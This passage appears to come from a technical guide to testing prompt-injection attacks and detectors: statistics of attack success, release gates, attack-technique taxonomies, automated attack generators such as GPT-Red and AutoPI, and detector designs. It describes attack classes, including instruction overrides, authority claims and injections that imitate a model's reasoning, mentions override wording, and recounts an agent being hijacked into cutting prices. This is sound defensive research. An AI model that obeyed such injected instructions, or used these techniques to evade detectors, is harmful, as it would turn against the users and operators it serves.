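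The 1.1% limit applies at best to attacks like those in the library, which isn't a random sample of future attacks. Many of the library's prompts may also be variations on one technique. If the 279 prompts carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the upper limit would be 9.5%. Attackers also choose their methods after the test and may use a route the library doesn't cover. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines this problem by scoring 13 models on two attack surfaces to see whether comparisons between the models stay the same.

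A low rate per attempt can also add up. If each attempt independently has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1.07% (the limit after 279 failures) | 10% | 66% | over 99.9% |

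A product could get a perfect score on 279 prompts even though a persistent attacker would break it two times out of three. Some model developers now report attack success rates by number of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average of 0.5% could mean that one scenario in 200 always fails and the rest never do, in which case repeating the same attack doesn't improve the attacker's chances. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 39%. Running every attack several times helps to distinguish these cases by showing whether the same few attacks succeed each time.

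Showing that attacks very rarely succeed takes many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts is at most 1%, a team would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. IMDA's guide gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but the correct figure is about 92,000. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only 63%.

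### From scores to a release decision

A release gate is a set of limits that a product must meet before it goes live. IMDA's voluntary Starter Kit tells organisations to set these limits before testing, so that nobody can move them to fit the results. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, it recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures on the benchmark. If no absolute limit is obvious, a team can compare the product with its previous version, the underlying model, similar products or a person doing the same job.

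IMDA gives the example of Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies that uses 1,600 prompts. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe. The threshold is below 100% because most users are benign and no application can stop every inventive attack. But an application could pass with 80 unsafe responses, all of the same kind, so even a single failure on a high-stakes case calls for investigation, even if the application passes overall.

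Passing a hard gate means only that the team has fixed the failures it knows about, and IMDA acknowledges that others may remain. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but an application that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of almost 6%.

For the shop, a gate might look like this, with limits chosen only for illustration:

| Measure | Scoring method | Limit |
|---|---|---|
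| Tool calls requested by a stranger | Log of tool calls | No successes |
| Another customer's data in an answer | Invented customer records | No successes |
| Forbidden content | Judge, with people reading every hit | No worse than the current version |
| False alarms on ordinary messages | 3,000 harmless messages | Below 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Parcel questions answered correctly | Expected answers | Within two percentage points of a run without filters |

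Because of the last two rows, the team can't pass by blocking everything. The 0.5% limit on false alarms equals 15 in 3,000 messages, but the team can accept no more than 8 if it wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%.

The team also has to decide how to treat partial successes. Jannawar recommends counting a "possible" result as a "success" in healthcare and finance, and having a person review it in education. For public chatbots, Jannawar recommends counting "possible" as a success for harmful content but having a person review it for data disclosure. The shop's assistant handles names and addresses, so it would be safer to count every partial disclosure as a success until someone has read it.

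Chance alone can change the score between versions, so the team should look at which attacks changed. Suppose 10 of 279 attacks worked on the old version and 15 work on the new one. If 8 attacks newly succeed and 3 that used to work now fail, the evidence that the product got worse is weak, since a fair coin gives at least 8 heads in 11 tosses about 11% of the time. More runs would help. But if one of the 8 exposes another customer's address, the hard gate blocks the release anyway.

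IMDA allows teams to adjust limits after testing, but only with evidence and a written record. They may tighten a limit if the remaining failures are worse than expected, or relax it if the failures do little harm or another safeguard contains them. Relaxing a limit is easy to abuse under deadline pressure, so someone outside the product team should approve it.

IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, system prompt, architecture or connected systems. A smaller set is enough for scheduled reviews, and user feedback may make new test cases necessary. Jannawar advises running the tests in an isolated copy of the application that matches the live configuration but doesn't share its data, and recording the scope, configuration and findings. The record should also include the judge's version, because changing the judge can change the score even if the product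 is the same.

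## Does a larger attack library find more weaknesses?

A larger library finds more weaknesses if the extra prompts use new techniques. Rewordings of existing prompts add much less. Suppose the shop's assistant is weak against only one technique, and a prompt that uses it works 30% of the time. A library of 340 prompts that omits this technique will never find the weakness. A library of 102 prompts, three for each of 34 techniques including this one, has a 66% chance of finding it (1 − 0.7³). Using ten prompts per technique, 340 in all, raises the chance to 97%.

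### Techniques and wordings

Public attack collections are less varied than their size suggests. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged 20 of them and removed exact duplicates, leaving 444,498 attack instructions. They labelled thousands of these and found that an attack usually combines several techniques, but the techniques come from only a few basic mechanisms. The total also includes every distinct entry from some public competitions, and in two of these only about 2% of entries succeeded.

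Their classification, PIAtlas, sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text, leaving aside what the text asks for and how it reaches the model. The technique in the shop's "pineapple" email, for example, is a plain request. An attacker could ask for a refund instead, and plant the request in a help page, without changing the technique. PIAtlas has six classes:

| What the attacker changes | Example of a technique | Techniques in the class |
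|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Overriding earlier instructions | 7 |
| The apparent source | Disguise as structured data | 5 |
| How easily a reader or filter can read the text | Switching language | 8 |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority | 7 |
| The situation | Fiction | 4 |
| The form of the answer | Forcing a fixed format | 3 |

Sorting attacks this way takes judgement, so many tools measure variety by comparing the attacks' text instead. Some count the word sequences that two attacks share. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and treat a large distance between them as a sign of variety. Both methods can overestimate or underestimate variety. Two emails that pose as notes from the shop's manager, one about invoices and one about parcels, share few words but use the same technique. Names, addresses and account numbers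 make up much of an attack's text, so they dominate the comparison. Two emails about the same parcel may also look alike but use different techniques.

An attack tool rewarded for varied wording can also score well on variety measures without using new techniques. RL-Hammer's developers found that it did this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Embeddings can still be useful. When Damianakis and Psounis instructed an embedding model to represent how an attack works rather than what it asks for, the agreement between its groupings and PIAtlas was about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

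### When more attacks gave worse training

Developers also use successful attacks to train models to resist injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger set of attacks makes better training material. Training material and tests have somewhat different requirements, but the quality of both depends on how many different weaknesses the attacks represent.

The attack tools RL-Hammer and PISmith use reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections, rewarding it for each one that works. Both were run on 560 tasks, each of which pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. Against an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

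He and colleagues then retrained copies of the agent on each set of attacks and tested them with three attack methods absent from the training. One method was static, and the other two were adaptive, revising each attack in response to the agent's behaviour for up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the highest of the three success rates on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. It also includes a second model, Llama-8B, and a third attack tool, PIPETTE's own. "Imitation" means the agent learned to copy recorded safe actions, while "reward" means it practised and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

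| Agent and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
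| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's larger set of attacks produced the less resistant agent in three of the four setups. Only one of those gaps is wide, at eight tasks. The other two are one and two tasks, and on Llama-8B the sets of attacks were almost the same size. Even the eight-task gap is uncertain, because if the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The more resistant agent in that setup also completed fewer harmless tasks (54.6%, against 60.8%), and an agent that does less is harder to hijack.

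The 40 tasks are also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones where static attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an agent would fail on AgentDojo as a whole. The comparison does show that finding more attacks doesn't reliably make an agent more robust.

### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues suspected that both tools had found a few techniques that worked and applied them to task after task. They built PIPETTE's attack tool so that repeating techniques would bring no benefit. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The software converts these descriptions into embeddings and looks for 32 recurring components, a few of which can be combined to reconstruct each embedding. These components are the list of known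 techniques.

When the tool produces a new attack, another language model grades how completely the known techniques explain it. The grade, scaled from 0 to 1, is the explainability score, and it sets an extra reward:

technique reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A working attack with a score of 0.75 therefore gets a reward of 0.25, and one that uses a completely new technique gets 1. A failed attack gets nothing, however original, which prevents the tool from being rewarded for gibberish. The software rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so a new technique soon stops counting as new. The tool still gets its ordinary reward for success, which is weighted twice as heavily.

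The same score can measure how well a collection of attacks prepares for attacks not used to build it. Against Qwen3-4B, the techniques in RL-Hammer's collection reached about 0.20 on the unseen static attacks and then stopped improving. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first two rebuilds, while PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60.

PIPETTE's tool collected the most attacks and also produced the most robust agent in all four setups, so collecting many attacks does no harm in itself. Technique variety is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, and He and colleagues don't claim that low variety explains the whole difference between the tools. PIPETTE's tool trained on twelve tasks at each step while the other two trained on four, which may have exposed it to more varied situations. Nobody has checked the grading model against human labels.

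The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to look for instructions in each tool output and to check that every planned tool call serves the user's request. The agent gets feedback on individual words as well as on the final result. Under the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, the attack's success rate on the 40 tasks fell from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both agents completed almost as many harmless tasks as before. The attacker was a small model with about 250 attempts per task, so a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

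### Counting techniques with AutoPI

AutoPI is an attack tool that uses PIAtlas as a checklist. For each scenario, it can begin with a fixed prompt, then writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques. Its longest version makes three more attempts with each sub-technique that fails, using a judge's account of what went wrong, for a maximum of 529 attempts per scenario.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measures coverage as the share of techniques with at least one successful injection, so an attack tool can break many scenarios with a few techniques and still have low coverage. In a comparison it cites from another system, ASPIRE, a search that kept refining known attacks succeeded more often than one that kept looking for new ones (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities while the search for new attacks found 81.

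Their own results on AgentDojo, against an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B, show a similar trade-off:

| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, going through all techniques | 31 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, reworking the fixed prompt | 20 | 68.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |

The adaptive attackers' success rates are measured under the same computing limit. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search but used ten fewer techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer who fixed that weakness might stop most of these attacks. The fixed prompt counts as using five techniques because a single text can combine several.

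The comparison favors AutoPI, because the same classification guides its search and is used to score the results. To limit this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every attacker's successes from the text alone, and they also compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead shrinks to 22.9 techniques against PIMiner's 20.4. On embedding distance, which doesn't use the classification, PIMiner equals or beats AutoPI when all scenarios are counted together, but AutoPI leads on those that the fixed prompt doesn't break. AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

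Coverage also depends on the target. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, AutoPI's full search broke only 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques. The search was just as broad, but fewer attacks worked. A team should therefore report both how many techniques its library tries and how many succeed, because few successes are much stronger evidence of a robust target when the team tried all 34 techniques than when it tried five.

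Leaving out a technique can make a product look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. If a team tests four of the six classes and then adds the other two, the product's weakest result can only stay the same or get worse. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the agent benchmarks usually used to evaluate defences cover only two to four classes. They also cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but an attacker confined to a single technique in only 36%. An attacker free to try anything may therefore still miss the technique that works best.

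Damianakis and Psounis didn't retrain a model on AutoPI's attacks, so whether its wider coverage leads to a more robust agent is still unknown. They cite jailbreak research in which training on a wider range of skills, with the training set kept the same size, improved resistance to unseen attacks. That design avoids one weakness of the PIPETTE comparison, where size and variety changed together.

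### Fixed and generated attacks in AegisLLM

Jannawar tested targets with AegisLLM's fixed library, assembled mostly from contests and papers, and with a program that generates new variants of the library's jailbreaks. The thesis reports that some targets resisted all 279 fixed prompts but failed against generated variants within three to five rounds. If so, a perfect score on the fixed library was weak evidence that those targets were secure.

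The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. Jannawar doesn't identify the targets that resisted everything, and the thesis's tables cover three others. The hardened chatbot in those tables had confirmed or possible failures on 38 (19%) of the 197 prompts from the fixed library that applied to it. The generator then succeeded against it in round five, but prompts from the library had already worked.

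The results also come from a single generated run on each target, with success in rounds three, five and four. "Success" means a score of at least 0.85 on an automatic scale. Answers score higher if they avoid refusal phrases, contain certain keywords and are long, so a long answer that discusses the system prompt without revealing it could score many of those points. The thesis reports no human check of these successes, so they are better treated as leads for a tester to confirm.

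The starting material also limits the attacks a generator produces. Jannawar's generator begins with ten jailbreaks, and Jannawar acknowledges that a narrow starting set will produce successful attacks clustered around a few techniques. Similarly, when AutoPI only reworked its fixed prompt, 99% of its successful attacks kept at least one of that prompt's techniques.

### GPT-Red and the limits of old attacks

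OpenAI has the largest published programme of this kind. *GPT‑Red* (2026), its July announcement, describes an attack model trained with about as much computing as some of the company's largest runs for improving a finished model. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found a working indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

GPT-Red's training explains only part of this lead. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, that GPT-5.5 without the special training roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack per scenario, and did much better once it could query the target and revise. They also caution that humans may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

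GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of techniques, as He and colleagues suspected of RL-Hammer and PISmith. Wallace and colleagues then trained it against many defenders with different strengths. After this change, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, so it can't be compared with AutoPI's 31 of 34.

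After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions of the attacker to train earlier models. This practice began with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement, but with GPT-5.2 according to the paper. GPT-Red's predecessor discovered a class of attack in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6.

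The results for GPT-5.6 are the clearest evidence that a fixed library can miss weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition, none worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, just under 4% succeeded. On harder sets of GPT-Red's attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the set.

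### What outsiders can check

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. This is a sensible precaution, but it limits what outsiders can verify. They can read the method and some sample attacks, test OpenAI's released models with their own tools, and compare models on a public version of the competition benchmark, which has 41 scenarios.

Outside researchers can't rerun the 84% result, count the techniques behind it or tell whether GPT-Red misses some kinds of attack. This matters most for the low success rates on GPT-5.6, since a model trained on one attacker's output may have learned the patterns in that attacker's prompts. The low rates could then mean that GPT-5.6 is robust, that GPT-Red is predictable, or some of both. The replayed human attacks are a more independent check, but they are old and fixed. Without releasing GPT-Red, OpenAI could let an outside group run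 it against targets of the group's choice and label the results by technique, which could settle more of the question.

AutoPI's code and the attacks it generated are public, so a team can rerun the tests, relabel the attacks or find errors in the scoring. Attackers can also download the code and attacks.

### Why keep a fixed library?

With a fixed library, only the product changes between two runs, so the results are easy to compare. Jannawar ran the same prompts against the basic and the hardened chatbot, and failures fell from 111 to 38. The results by file show that the stronger system prompt helped more with requests for sensitive data, where failures fell from 24 to 4 out of 52, than with encoded prompts, where they fell from 17 to 9 out of 25.

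Such a comparison still needs enough prompts. Jannawar argues that encoded and story-based prompts got past the hardened chatbot's defences better than direct ones did. Out of 25 prompts of each type, 9 encoded, 5 story-based and 8 direct prompts succeeded. One extra success is no evidence that encoded prompts work better than direct ones, and the story-based prompts did worse.

Fixed attacks also need far fewer agent runs than adaptive ones. He and colleagues ran each fixed attack on 420 tasks but limited their adaptive attacks to 40, because running both adaptive methods on all 420 could have taken 209,160 agent runs for every defence they tested. AutoPI's full search needed about 305,000 agent runs for 946 scenarios, while its fixed prompt needed one run per scenario. With so few runs, a team can rerun its regression set after every change.

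The shop could use generated attacks only for larger releases. When one succeeds, the team should add it to the fixed library under the technique it uses, with only a few of its variants.

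## How do prompt-injection detectors work?

Some prompt-injection detectors compare a text with known phrases, training examples or the user's request, while others check how a language model reacts to it. Injections are hard to detect in the shop's mail because it is full of requests, nearly all from customers who only want their parcel.

### Pattern rules

The simplest detector searches text for a list of patterns, usually written as regular expressions. A pattern might match "ignore" or "disregard" within a few words of "instructions". Matching takes almost no time, and a person can read the pattern that caused an alarm.

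Munirathinam (2026) explains in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that rules are precise on known wording but miss paraphrases and attacks in other languages. On three public attack collections, the rules of Munirathinam's open-source detector caught about 92% of explicit overrides but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections without override keywords. Munirathinam then added a method from bioinformatics that aligns a text with known attacks and gives partial credit for synonyms. It caught more attacks but also raised ten more false alarms on 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks.

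### Small encoders

An encoder is a small language model that reads a whole text and outputs a label instead of writing a reply. Developers take an encoder already trained on general text and fine-tune (further train) it on examples labelled "attack" or "harmless". Prompt Guard 2 (the successor to Meta's PromptGuard) and PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) work this way.

The encoder breaks the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes one number for each label. A standard formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1. In an example from Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation, a greeting gets an attack score of 0.001 and an explicit attempt to override instructions gets 1.000.

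A team also needs to know what a detector's label means. In Meta's model card for the current version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, "malicious" covers only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. The first version also had an "injection" label, which its model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, recommended for third-party content, where nobody expects instructions. Meta later dropped that label as too broad to be useful. The shop's "pineapple" email makes a plain request without mentioning earlier instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 could let it through and still be working as designed.

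### From windows to a verdict

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or somewhat less than 400 English words. Longer text goes through four steps:

1. The application splits the text into windows of up to 512 tokens.
2. The detector scores each window separately.
3. The application takes the highest score as the score for the whole text.
4. If that score is above the threshold, the application flags the text.

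Suppose a detector splits an email thread into four windows and scores them 0.01, 0.03, 0.94 and 0.02. The maximum is 0.94, so the detector flags the thread at a threshold of 0.5 but passes it at 0.95. Detectors use the maximum rather than the average, which would be only 0.25 here, because one planted sentence is enough to do harm.

When Liu ran fifteen detectors as their documentation specified, most cut off long text at the limit instead of splitting it, so a team should check that its own setup reads all of the text. Splitting can cut an instruction in half. Sheltron, another small detector, uses 1,024-token windows that start every 768 tokens. Neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, so any instruction shorter than that appears whole in at least one window.

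Each extra window is another chance of a false alarm, and the chances add up just as they do for an attacker's repeated attempts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, to a document with N independent windows, and gives its inverse, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), for the per-window rate that keeps a document's rate at α:

| Windows | Documents flagged, at 1% per window | Per-window rate needed for 1% per document |
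|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 402 | 98% | 0.0025% |

The last row is a real case, a 2,000-word document that the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* splits into 402 windows.

Real windows aren't independent. A newsletter that triggers the detector in one window will often trigger it in several, so the true false-alarm rate for documents is usually lower than the table shows. It is safer to choose the threshold from the maximum scores of whole harmless documents, at the lengths the application handles. A threshold chosen on short chat messages will raise too many alarms on long email threads.

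Larger windows give a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but a short injection makes up less of the text in a larger window. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, found that most detectors missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms as windows grew, and that no window size balanced the two well.

Very short windows can cause false alarms too. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) scored 300 contract passages cut to different lengths. Most detectors rarely flagged them, but the first Prompt Guard's flag rate fell by 37 percentage points when the passages were lengthened from 64 to 96 tokens. A 1,050-token email leaves a last window of 26 tokens. Starting that window earlier, so that it is full, avoids the problem.

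### Training data and over-blocking

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) combined 20 public datasets to train its detector, for a total of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. A language model wrote some of the injections to cover rare formats, such as spreadsheets and log files.

An encoder learns whatever separates attacks from harmless text. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks, the detector may rely on that word alone and flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu call this over-defence and built a test set, NotInject, to measure it. They looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in harmless text, then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one to three of them. The first Prompt Guard classified fewer than 1% of these sentences as harmless.

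To fix their own detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences that passed rose from 64% to 87%, while the share of attacks caught stayed about the same. So much of the over-blocking had been caused by a lack of harmless training text containing these tokens. The gain on real traffic may be smaller, because the same language model wrote the new training texts and the test sentences in much the same way.

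Meta instead changed the training objective for Prompt Guard 2, adding a penalty for extreme raw outputs on harmless training text. Meta says the penalty reduced false alarms on unfamiliar text.

Newer detectors can still react to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite model flagged 2 of 113 harmless NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 12 of 113 with three. Harmless documents may also quote whole attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) collected 2,386 documents on security topics, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21% of them. A detector could similarly flag a help page where the shop warns customers about scam emails.

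The form of the training text also matters. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs with instructions it had trained on and 56% of those with the other nine. Having seen the wording did not appear to help, though nine instructions is a small sample. The shop should therefore train its detector on attacks and harmless text in the formats of its own emails and order records.

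The right harmless text also depends on who runs the detector. Jacob and colleagues point out that a developer needs to cover only their own application's traffic, while a model provider screening every customer's traffic must also avoid false alarms on ordinary chat.

A new product has no record of past attacks to train a detector on. SecWest's conference talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes starting with synthetic attacks and using an automated judge to check their labels. Later, the developers add attacks that the detector missed and legitimate prompts that it blocked to the training data. They release a retrained version only if recall doesn't drop and false alarms stay within a set limit.

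### Fine-tuned generative guards

A generative guard is a chat model fine-tuned to answer with a verdict. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes one built from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The guard reads a message in chat format and compares its raw outputs for "safe" and "unsafe". Picking the larger is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. This guard produces only the verdict, so it works much like an encoder. Other generative guards write out their reasoning, or read a policy in plain language so that a developer can change the rules without retraining.

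Where they could, Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic, such as drugs and pharmacology. They also applied the same disguises, such as swapped characters, to both kinds so the guard wouldn't learn to treat a disguise as proof of an attack. The guard covers harmful requests as well as injections but gives no category, so the shop can't tell from an alarm whether the guard found a harmful request or an injection.

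### When the same sentence is an instruction or data

Wording alone isn't enough to identify a prompt injection. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example of "Delete all previous output", which is ordinary advice in a disk tool's manual but an attack in a news article that an assistant retrieves. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) has a milder example. A user asks an assistant to copy a recipe's ingredients to a shopping list, and the filter mistakes the cooking steps, which are instructions for the cook, for an injection.

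A detector that receives only the text of a message has to give "please change the delivery address" the same score whether it comes from a logged-in customer or a stranger's email. The shop's assistant should handle the request in the first case and ignore it in the second.

One solution is to show a general chat model the user's request and the tool output together. Liu asked two such models whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, and told them to answer "No" for ordinary requests between people. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" for the model's first word:

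score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The wording of the question affects what such a judge catches. Liu's question was about actions and tasks, and one of the judges caught only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one wording, so a better question might help the judges catch more. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, which could influence its answer.

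Rai instead trained a small model on pairs of a user's question and retrieved text. One large model wrote and labelled the examples, a second labelled them independently, and the small model learned from the examples where the labels matched. Hiding the retrieved text made the detector miss every attack. Hiding the question mainly caused more false alarms, so the detector uses the question mainly to recognise legitimate instructions.

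Rai also tested 120 pairs in which the same sentence is harmless in one text and malicious in another. The model got both right in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for a public detector that was given only the retrieved text. But the second large model disagreed with at least one label in roughly half of the pairs, which makes this result less certain.

Extra context helps only if the detector was trained to use it. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of the text. In Liu's tests, tagging tool outputs correctly instead of as "other" cut the false alarm rate from 29% to 11% on one benchmark and from 86% to 4% on another. Adding the user's request as well, a use Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe, raised the rates to 26% and 70%.

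*AlignSentinel* (2026) sorts text into three classes: no instruction, an instruction that fits the task, and an instruction that conflicts with it. A customer's "please reply by Friday" belongs in the second class, whereas a detector with two labels has to label it as either an attack or plain information.

### Reading attention and activations

Some detectors look inside the language model while it processes the text. A model has many attention heads, components that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. *Attention Tracker* (2024) is based on the observation that, during an injection, some heads shift attention from the user's request to the injected text. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score for one head as:

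focus score = attention on the request / (attention on the request + attention on the data)

If a head gives 0.3 to the request and 0.1 to an email, its score is 0.75. If an injection reverses those numbers, the score falls to 0.25. The developer first runs harmless and injected examples and keeps the heads whose scores differ clearly between the two groups. By default, the gap between the groups' averages must exceed four times the sum of their standard deviations. The detector then averages those heads' scores and flags the text if the average is below a threshold.

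Kawasaki and Lee found that this did little better than chance on AgentDojo with most model families, although they tested only 51 samples. Long, structured tool outputs seem to shift the distribution of attention by themselves. Giving each head its own weight improved detection overall, but the detector still needed training data from the application where it would run.

Activations are the internal numbers that a model computes at each layer. *Get my drift?* (2024) compares them before and after the model reads outside text and trains a simple classifier on the difference. The paper counts any task in that text as an injection unless the user asked for it, even if the task is on topic.

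Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, need no attack examples. For a recipe assistant, they pair requests that break its rules, such as a question about recycling, with permitted ones, such as how to make a cake. About 30 pairs can be enough. At each layer, they subtract the average activations for permitted requests from those for forbidden ones, which gives a direction v. A new input with activations h then gets the score:

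score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The detector measures how far the input lies in the "forbidden" direction, combines the scores from the most useful layers, and compares the result with a threshold. This method suits direct injections that take an assistant outside its purpose. It may do less well against a planted request to forward an order, since handling orders is the shop assistant's job.

Classifiers that read activations can learn to rely on text length and position in the conversation instead of the injection itself. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) trained a baseline on seven numbers describing only those features. This baseline scored nearly as well as the activation classifiers on the standard test, because injections there come at predictable points and make the text longer. The activation classifiers still distinguished many attacks from otherwise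 identical harmless text, so they had also learned something about injections.

All these methods need access to the model's internals, as *DriftNet* (2026) notes, so the shop can't use them on a model it rents through a provider's interface. It could run a separate open model as a detector, but would then be measuring how that model reacts rather than how the rented one does.

### Known-answer checks

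A known-answer check tests whether a text can make a language model disregard its instructions. The detector asks a separate model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, which is the text under test. If the string is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and the detector flags it. An attacker can't simply include the string in the text, because it is secret.

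*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved the check by making the separate model easier to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. First, an algorithm searches for injections that would control the application's model but leave the secret string in the detector's reply. The detector model is then trained to omit the string when it reads those injections and to repeat it when it reads clean text. The check returns only yes or no, so a team has no threshold to adjust.

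The method works less well when the attacker wants the same task done with a different result, for example when a spam message tries to get a spam filter to label it harmless. Such a message may contain no new instruction. The check also does not use the user's request, so a harmless instruction could trigger it. Liu and colleagues reported almost no false alarms, but they tested on tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, where clean text rarely contains instructions for the model. *AlignSentinel*'s tests include instructions that fit the task, and DataSentinel raised very many false alarms in the direct-injection tests.

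### Speed and cost

| Design | Reported time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 15 ms (PIGuard) | Li and Liu |
| Encoder | 19 or 92 ms (Prompt Guard 2, small or large) | Meta |
| Generative guard, verdict only | 14 ms (0.6 billion parameters) | Oblakov and colleagues |
| Small model that writes a reason first | 293 to 404 ms | Rai |
| Activation check | 110 ms | Wang and colleagues |
| General chat model | 7.9 seconds (GPT-4o in 2024) | Li and Liu |

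These times come from different hardware and texts, so only large differences are meaningful. Li and Liu timed the first Prompt Guard at 15 ms, while Meta reports 92 ms for the same model on a full window. Oblakov and colleagues' guard took 14 ms in one configuration and 33 ms in another.

For a single question about a parcel, a detector may need to check the customer's message, the help pages and each tool output. Checking twenty windows of text at 19 ms each takes almost 0.4 seconds one after another, though a server can process them in parallel.

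The shop could also run a fast encoder with a low threshold on every text and send only flagged texts to a slower model. If the encoder flags 2% of texts and the second check takes 7.9 seconds, the average added delay is about 0.16 seconds per text. The second model can overrule false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the encoder missed.

### After a flag

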